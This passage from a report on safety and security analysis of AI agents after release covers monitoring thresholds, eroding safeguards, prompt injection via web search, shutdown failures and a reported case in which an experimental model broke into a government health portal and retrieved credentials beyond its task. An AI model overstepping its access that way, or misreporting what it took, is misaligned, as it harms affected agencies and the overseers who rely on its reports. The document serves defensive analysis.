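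Official guidance covers these stages unevenly. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore published the final version of *Securing Agentic AI*, an addendum to its general guidelines on securing AI, in June 2026 after a public consultation. The addendum gives owners of agentic systems practical controls across the development lifecycle, with examples such as coding assistants and fraud detection.

| | Singapore's addendum | Australian guidance and partners |
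|---|---|---|
| Stages | The development lifecycle | Design, development, deployment and operation |
| Retirement | Left to the general guidelines of 2024 | No section |
| Security | The main subject | The main subject |
| Safety | Not specifically addressed | A recommendation to treat it concurrently with security |
| Help with joint analysis | Mapping of workflows, for threats | Names STPA, STPA-Sec and a related method for investigating incidents |

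Digital Watch's *Singapore launches comprehensive guidelines to secure AI systems* reports that the general guidelines cover planning and design through to end of life. Owners should therefore read the two documents together.

The Australian guidance comes closer to asking for a joint analysis. It recommends using STPA to address safety and security together throughout an agent's lifecycle. But this recommendation is a single line near the end, in a section on future risks, and the guidance gives no procedure for following it. Nearly all the practical advice before it consists of security controls.

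The agencies are much firmer about the concept stage. They say organisations should use agentic AI only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and should consider whether they could simply eliminate a low-value process. Taken literally, this rules out a calendar agent that reads medical appointments. An office following the advice could still use a calendar agent that sees only when people are free.

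Singapore's addendum is voluntary and, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), does not specifically address AI safety. Yet one of the two main risks it identifies is "rogue actions", in which agents perform unintended or harmful tasks. That description fits many accidents and cases of overstepping, so a team that follows the addendum will examine some safety problems as part of its security analysis. The team could easily miss harmful omissions, such as an email that the agent never sends. Another Singaporean authority, IMDA (2026), updated a separate governance framework for agentic AI in May, so system owners are left to combine documents from two bodies.

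## Joint analysis after release: monitoring, changes, incidents and retirement

A release decision covers the agent as it was when it was approved. After that, the model, tools, permissions, data sources, users and known attacks can all change, and any change can make part of the analysis wrong.

The operator makes some changes itself, such as adding a tool, and can bring the safety and security specialists together beforehand. Other changes come from outside. The supplier may replace the model, or a researcher may publish a new attack, and the operator learns of these only by checking for them.

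An agent's permissions can allow more damage over time even if nobody changes them. The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. The agent's owners check these permissions only when they deploy it. Over time, other agents come to rely on its output and trust its actions. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in its workflow and uses the agent's access to alter contracts and approve payments.

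New users have a similar effect. The calendar analysis assumed one user. If Bob starts using the same agent, it may store both users' appointments in the same memory. The agent could then mix them up, or Bob could ask it what the first user is doing at noon.

### Turning assumptions into alarms

Each assumption needs a measurement that would change if the assumption stopped being true, along with a threshold, an owner and a planned response. The table lists these for the calendar agent. The thresholds are examples, and a real team would set its own.

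| Assumption | What to measure | Threshold | Owner | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has only the tools in the analysis | The live list of tools and their descriptions | Any difference | Operator | Disable the new or altered tool |
| The model is the one the team tested | The version recorded with each action | Any change | Operator | Return to proposals only, and repeat the tests |
| The user reads each approval question | Time taken to answer | Most answers in a week take under 2 seconds | Product owner | Ask the user, and redesign the question |
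| Few moves bypass approval | Number and age of exceptions | Any exception older than 30 days | Safety specialist | End it or justify it again |
| Only the user changes guest lists | Changes by anyone else | Any change to a private event | Security specialist | Hold emails about that event |
| Routine notices contain no private details | A random sample of notices | One confirmed leak | Safety specialist | Pause notices and investigate |
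| The list of hostile causes is current | Newly published attacks | One that fits the agent | Security specialist | Test it, and add it to the analysis |

Some of these measurements are only hints. A user who answers in one second may be ignoring the question or may already know that the meeting can move.

If 1% of notices leaked private details, a random sample of 300 would have only about a 5% chance of containing no leaks (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A clean sample of that size is therefore good evidence that the rate of accidental leaks is below 1%, but it provides little evidence about attacks that haven't started yet.

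*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* suggests measurements for companies that use coding agents internally, including the share of activity covered by monitors, the time from an alert to an intervention, the quality of sampled reviews, and the amount of agent-written code compared with the reviewers' capacity. The paper recommends publishing only aggregate figures and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence, because the details could help an attacker.

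### Safeguards that no longer match the model

One of the paper's eight hazards is that a company's safeguards do not match the abilities or autonomy of its model. This can happen without any fault in the safeguards. For example, a new model might make longer chains of calls than the old one, so an approval rule written for single calls would no longer cover what it does.

The researchers write three levels of constraint for this hazard. The safeguards must always match the model. If they don't, the company must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what they can cover. If the mismatch has already caused a loss, the company must stop the model, examine everything it did during the mismatch, repair the harm, and test the safeguards before restarting.

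The last level is the reason the table records the model version with each action. Without the version, the operator of the calendar agent could not tell which emails and moves to examine.

Another hazard is an agent that acts faster than people can detect a problem and intervene. The paper's remedy is to slow the agent down or hold its output until oversight catches up. Suppose an alarm about the calendar agent takes 4 minutes to reach the operator, who needs 6 minutes to decide. If emails go out immediately, pausing the agent can prevent only later ones. A 10-minute delay on emails written by the model would let the operator stop the first one as well. Template notices could still go out immediately.

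Stopping an agent quickly may not undo its action, since other software may already have used the result. For instance, if a room-booking system has released the noon slot, pausing the agent will not restore the booking.

### FRAM and the slow erosion of safeguards

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which looks at ordinary variation instead of unsafe commands, comes from a 2012 book by Erik Hollnagel. Analysts break the work into functions and describe each one by up to six aspects. For the function "notify the attendees", these could be:

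| Aspect | Meaning | Calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it transforms | An approved move |
| Output | The result | A notice to each attendee |
| Precondition | What must be true first | The calendar shows the new time |
| Resource | What the function uses | The mail service's daily allowance |
| Control | What regulates it | The template and the privacy rule |
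| Time | Its deadline or timing | Before the meeting's old start time |

Two functions are coupled if the output of one is an input, control or other aspect of the other. The analysts then ask what combined effect, called resonance, would result if several coupled functions varied at once, each by an acceptable amount.

The researchers modelled a company's coding agent with six functions. Four are the developer's work, the agent's work, code review and monitoring. The other two, computing infrastructure and company policy, are background functions. Policy has the widest influence because it regulates all four kinds of work.

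Over several months, staff may grant more exceptions to permissions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave review requirements unchanged while the amount of code grows. Each decision can be reasonable by itself, but the same pressures to work faster and reduce false alarms cause all of them, so the controls weaken at the same time.

Suppose that three independent safeguards each miss 10% of errors. Together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%. If each one's miss rate rises to 20%, together they miss 0.8%, eight times as many. Someone monitoring only one safeguard would see its misses double, and might accept that.

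Growth alone can also reduce the share of agent activity that people review. According to one developer's report cited in the paper, people there review roughly 30 summaries of agent activity a week. If the number of summaries rises from 60 to 120 a week, a team with that capacity goes from reading half of them to reading a quarter, even though nobody has decided to review less.

FRAM also shows a sudden version of the problem, when a company changes models overnight and its monitors are still tuned to the old one. In another pattern, the agent's code becomes part of the codebase it reads before its next task. Its biases can then enter the tests and examples people use to judge later work. Similarly, if the office bases its alarm for unusual activity on the meetings moved last month, and the calendar agent moved most of them, its habit of moving Dana's meetings will look normal.

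The researchers worked from public documents and showed how safeguards could erode, but they had no evidence that this is happening at any company. They had to set aside FRAM's usual assumption that technology varies little, because an AI agent's output varies a great deal. They dropped two candidate patterns, one because existing controls made it unrealistic and the other because it was an ordinary software-quality problem.

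FRAM also assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it doesn't cover anyone who deliberately adapts to the controls. In a joint analysis, a security specialist should therefore ask who could exploit each pattern. For example, if the calendar's user exempts one meeting after another from approval, the agent may eventually move an important client's meeting by mistake, and a rival could cause the same move by sending an urgent invitation.

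### Adding web search to the calendar agent

Suppose the operator adds a fourth tool, `web_search`, so the agent can check train times and restaurant opening hours before it proposes a new time. This change needs joint safety and security analysis because both mistakes and attacks can start from a search result.

A tool's output can influence later calls to any tool, including itself. Three tools gave 3² = 9 ordered pairs, and four give 4² = 16. (The earlier counts of 6 and 12 left out a tool's influence on its own later calls.) In three of the seven new pairs, web text can reach the calendar and mail tools. In another three, results from those tools can reach the search service, and in the last, a search result can influence the next search.

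The more familiar danger comes from text that web search brings in. The Australian guidance warns that adding such text to a model's context can allow prompt injection. A stranger needs the user's address to send an invitation, but the author of a web page only needs the page to appear in search results, where many people's agents may read it. Limiting invitations from each sender does not prevent this. A genuine page that still shows last year's timetable could also lead the agent to choose an impossible time.

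The outward route is easier to miss because a search tool seems read-only. To check the clinic's opening hours, the agent might search for the clinic and the treatment, and so tell the search company about the appointment. In the labelling scheme of Doshi and colleagues, the tool's results should be marked "untrusted", and the tool needs a label showing that it sends data out.

The analysts can follow the links from the losses to the causes and mark what the new tool affects, without starting the analysis again.

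| Part of the analysis | What stands | What needs work |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | L-1 to L-4 | Check whether the agent could now harm anyone outside the office |
| Hazards | H-1 to H-4 | Add one for any new loss |
| Control structure | The existing links | Add the search service, and note that its results may not show who wrote a page or when |
| Unsafe control actions | E1 to E6 and U1 to U6 | Add a row for `web_search` |
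| Causes of E1 and U1 | 4 of the 16 accidental and deliberate entries, those about the calendar and mail tools | Review the other 12, on decisions, the agent's picture of the world, and feedback |
| Overstepping | The limits already recorded | Ask what the agent might search for, or act on, to finish a task |
| Rules | The template for notices and the approval of moves | Extend the privacy rule to search queries |
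| Tests | Tests of the template's wording | Repeat the tests for planted instructions, using web pages |

H-1 still applies only because the analysts had already widened it from outgoing email to any text that other people can read. The old unsafe control actions also still apply, because they don't mention causes.

The new row could contain these entries:

- Given: the agent puts private details into a search query [H-1].
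- Not given: the agent moves a lunch without checking that the restaurant is open [H-3].
- Mistimed: the agent checks the trains only after it has moved the meeting [H-3].
- Wrong duration: the agent moves a meeting, then keeps searching and delays the notice [H-2].

Strictly extending the privacy rule would block every query based on an event, even a search for trains to a public conference, because the search company is never on the guest list. The program could instead build the query from a place and time that the user has marked as safe to share. The user would then have to look up the clinic's opening hours without the agent.

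The list of losses depends on what "web search" includes. A tool that only returns short extracts from a search company gives the agent little chance to harm other organisations. If the tool can also open pages and submit forms, the agent can act on other people's computers, so the list needs to include harm to third parties. A case from June 2026, discussed below, shows that this loss is realistic.

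The operator should also be able to return to the three-tool version. The Australian guidance recommends keeping versions known to behave well. But removing the search tool does not remove notes the agent stored while using it, so the rollback has to cover memory too.

### Language models as analysts

If every change requires this much checking, teams will be tempted to give the work to a language model. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* used language models to help with its STECA, STPA and FRAM analyses. For STPA, a model wrote about 250 scenarios for the unsafe control actions. The researchers checked these scenarios but found them too detailed to use, and a second instance then grouped them into 35 general types. The researchers warn that this kind of help can influence which scenarios people consider and does not guarantee full coverage.

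*Who Analyses the Analyser?*, which applies STPA to its own analysis tool, is a more direct test. The tool creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action. The model must fill in each entry or explain why it doesn't apply, so it can't silently skip a combination. But the model can still overlook a controller or a command, in which case the tool creates no entries for it.

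The researchers used an analysis of AI-assisted safety tools to derive 21 rules for the content of an analysis and 8 for managing the tool, such as logging every model call. They then ran the tool on a description of its own design to see how many of these rules its analysis would recover.

| Models used | Content rules recovered, out of 21 | Management rules recovered, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 18 | 8 |
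| A weaker pair | 12 | 3 |

The stronger pair did much better, so a team that changes its analysis model has reason to check its earlier work. However, the test looked for matching words in the output, and the rules came from the same method. The test shows that a capable model can reproduce a known set of concerns, which is easier than finding a concern that nobody has listed.

The researchers also report that, in an early experiment, the tool seemed to jump to full coverage of the management rules, but the jump disappeared when they repeated the test with fixed settings. A team could make the same mistake by running the tool before and after adding web search and attributing every difference to that change. The tool therefore records the model version, the settings and a digital fingerprint of the input for each run.

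Even with those records, comparing two analyses is hard. At first the tool compared names, and it reported total disagreement when two models used different names for the same controllers. It now measures the overlap between the sets of words A and B in two entries:

overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The tool matches two entries if their word overlap, the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words, is above 0.4. For example, "agent emails private details outside" and "agent sends confidential information externally" share one of nine distinct words, so their overlap is about 0.11 and the tool treats them as different findings. Comparing entries by meaning instead raised the match rate by 43 to 61 percentage points. Some findings that look new in a repeated analysis may therefore be earlier findings in different words.

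Using a model for the analysis also creates security problems. The model reads suppliers' descriptions of their tools, and text planted in a description could steer the result. The completed list of attack scenarios is also sensitive, so the team needs to know what the model's supplier stores. If the same model runs the agent and analyses it, the analysis may have the same blind spots as the agent.

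One reasonable approach is to have a different model draft the changed rows and have the two specialists write their own short lists before reading the draft. People should decide which entries to drop, because a false entry takes only a few minutes to check, but a wrongly deleted one may not come up again until an incident.

### Responding before anyone knows the cause

OpenAI asked an experimental model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces the company's account of the incident. The model was meant to use published statistics, but it found a way into non-public parts of the Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency, where it ran commands and retrieved internal files. OpenAI says the model did not access individual patients' records.

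Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the dates from documents released in the Australian parliament.

| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
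| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the incident | 92 |

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) dates the access to 18 June, which was still the date in the United States at the time.

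Whether this was an accident or an attack depends on whose system the analyst is examining. For OpenAI, an agent overstepped its task and nobody intended harm. For Services Australia, an outsider ran commands on its server without permission, which is a security incident whatever the motive. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) refers to AI cyber behaviour "whether malicious or unintentional".

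The urgent work was the same whether the incident was labelled a safety or a security incident. The weakness stayed open for 88 days after the agent used it, and a criminal could have used it too. OpenAI knew about it for at least 34 of those days. Services Australia had not noticed the access on its own. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would also examine why its systems had missed it.

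Treating the case purely as a cyber incident also affected who heard about it. On 19 September, an adviser to the responsible minister asked whether Services Australia had involved the AI Safety Institute. Its security chief replied that it had not, because staff had first focused on verifying the problem, limiting it and looking for further intrusion. That order was sensible for protecting one portal, but specialists in AI behaviour might have asked sooner where else the model had been active. In its review, OpenAI found activity affecting three other Australian public bodies, although it says some of this involved only publicly available material.

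Early reports can also be wrong. OpenAI said in its email of 10 September that its review had found no evidence of access to credentials, and a government briefing on 18 September repeated this. In its later statement, the company said that the model did retrieve credentials. Anyone who relied on the email might have left old passwords in use. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had learnt that it is "better to inform, even with partial information".

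The operator of the calendar agent can prepare a first response that works whatever the cause. When someone complains about the medical email, the operator pauses the agent, saves the logs, memory and calendar, replaces the agent's credentials, and tells the user what happened. The operator saves the calendar because a stranger who planted an instruction in an invitation could later withdraw the invitation. If the cause turns out to be an ordinary mistake, the operator has lost a few minutes replacing the credentials.

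The cause becomes important once the incident is contained. If it was an attack, the operator has to look for other victims and expect another attempt. If the agent made a mistake, the operator checks whether the same standing instructions have produced similar emails for other users. If the agent overstepped its authority, the operator has to decide what its limits should be. Cisco labels drift and outside direction separately because they need different controls. This is a good reason to investigate the cause, but not to delay containment. Cisco's analysis of the Hugging Face incident uses two labels, one for gaming a measure of success and one for exceeding authority.

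Spreading news of a weakness before it is closed could help attackers, so the owner of the affected system should hear of it immediately and in private, and the details should be published later. The plan should name contacts who will read the message at once, and the operator should test that they answer.

Repairs can cause harm too. If the operator reverses every move from the past week, Bob may miss a meeting whose new time he had accepted. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* also describes overcorrection, in which a past failure leads people to stop a system that is working normally. In Cisco's scheme, a successful reversal may clear the label for the harmful outcome, but the unauthorised action stays on record.

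The Australian guidance recommends Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST) for the later investigation, because it looks for causes throughout the system. In the Medicare case, investigators using CAST could ask why the model could reach a live government server during training and why its monitors raised no effective alarm. They could also ask why the portal accepted commands without a password, and why an urgent warning went to an inbox that staff checked once a day. They can start on all of these questions without settling whether the event was an accident or an attack.

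### Retirement

After the breach, Services Australia also began considering longer-term options for retiring the portal. Retiring an agent takes more than stopping its main program, because its access, data and unfinished work can remain elsewhere.

| What remains | Possible accident | Possible attack | What the owner should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | An old script keeps editing the calendar | Someone uses a forgotten key to read the mailbox | Cancel each credential at the service that issued it, then check that the service refuses it |
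| Stored memory | A new agent imports the outdated note that Dana's meetings can always move | An intruder finds medical details in a backup | List every copy, delete those nobody needs, and set a deletion date for the rest |
| Scheduled tasks | A weekly task sends notices about cancelled meetings | Someone takes over a task that still has the agent's permissions | Stop the tasks and look for other processes that the agent started |
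| Dependent systems | The room-booking system waits for notices that never come | Another agent accepts a forged message in the retired agent's name | Replace the connection and remove the trust |

The order matters because if the owner cancels the credentials first, the agent can't send pending notices, and if the owner deletes the memory first, perhaps nobody will know which meetings it was still arranging. It is better to stop new work, finish or hand over what is pending, and move dependent systems to a replacement before stopping the scheduled tasks, cancelling the credentials and deleting the memory. If the owner suspects an intruder, they have to cancel the credentials first, and people must send the notices instead of the agent.

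*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* lists ways a shutdown can fail. A program may keep using a stored credential after someone has changed its permissions, and processes it started may keep running after the main program stops. Some shutdown commands also work only if the program responds, so they fail if it has frozen. The owner should therefore be able to cut off the calendar agent's access from within the calendar and mail services.

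The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a register of agents, regularly comparing it with the agents that are running, and refusing any key that is not on the register. They also recommend credentials that expire when a job is complete. If an office forgets about an old agent, the agent then loses its access unless someone renews them.

The people who relied on the agent are harder to list. An office that has stopped arranging its own meetings may miss changes once the agent is gone, so H-2, in which attendees and the calendar have different times, can still occur. A trial shutdown, with the operator ready to restore the service, will reveal some of these dependencies. It should be long enough to include the least frequent regular task, because a one-week trial could miss a report that someone needs once a month. After the final shutdown, the owner can keep the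 agent's name on the register, marked as retired, so that any later request in its name raises an alarm.
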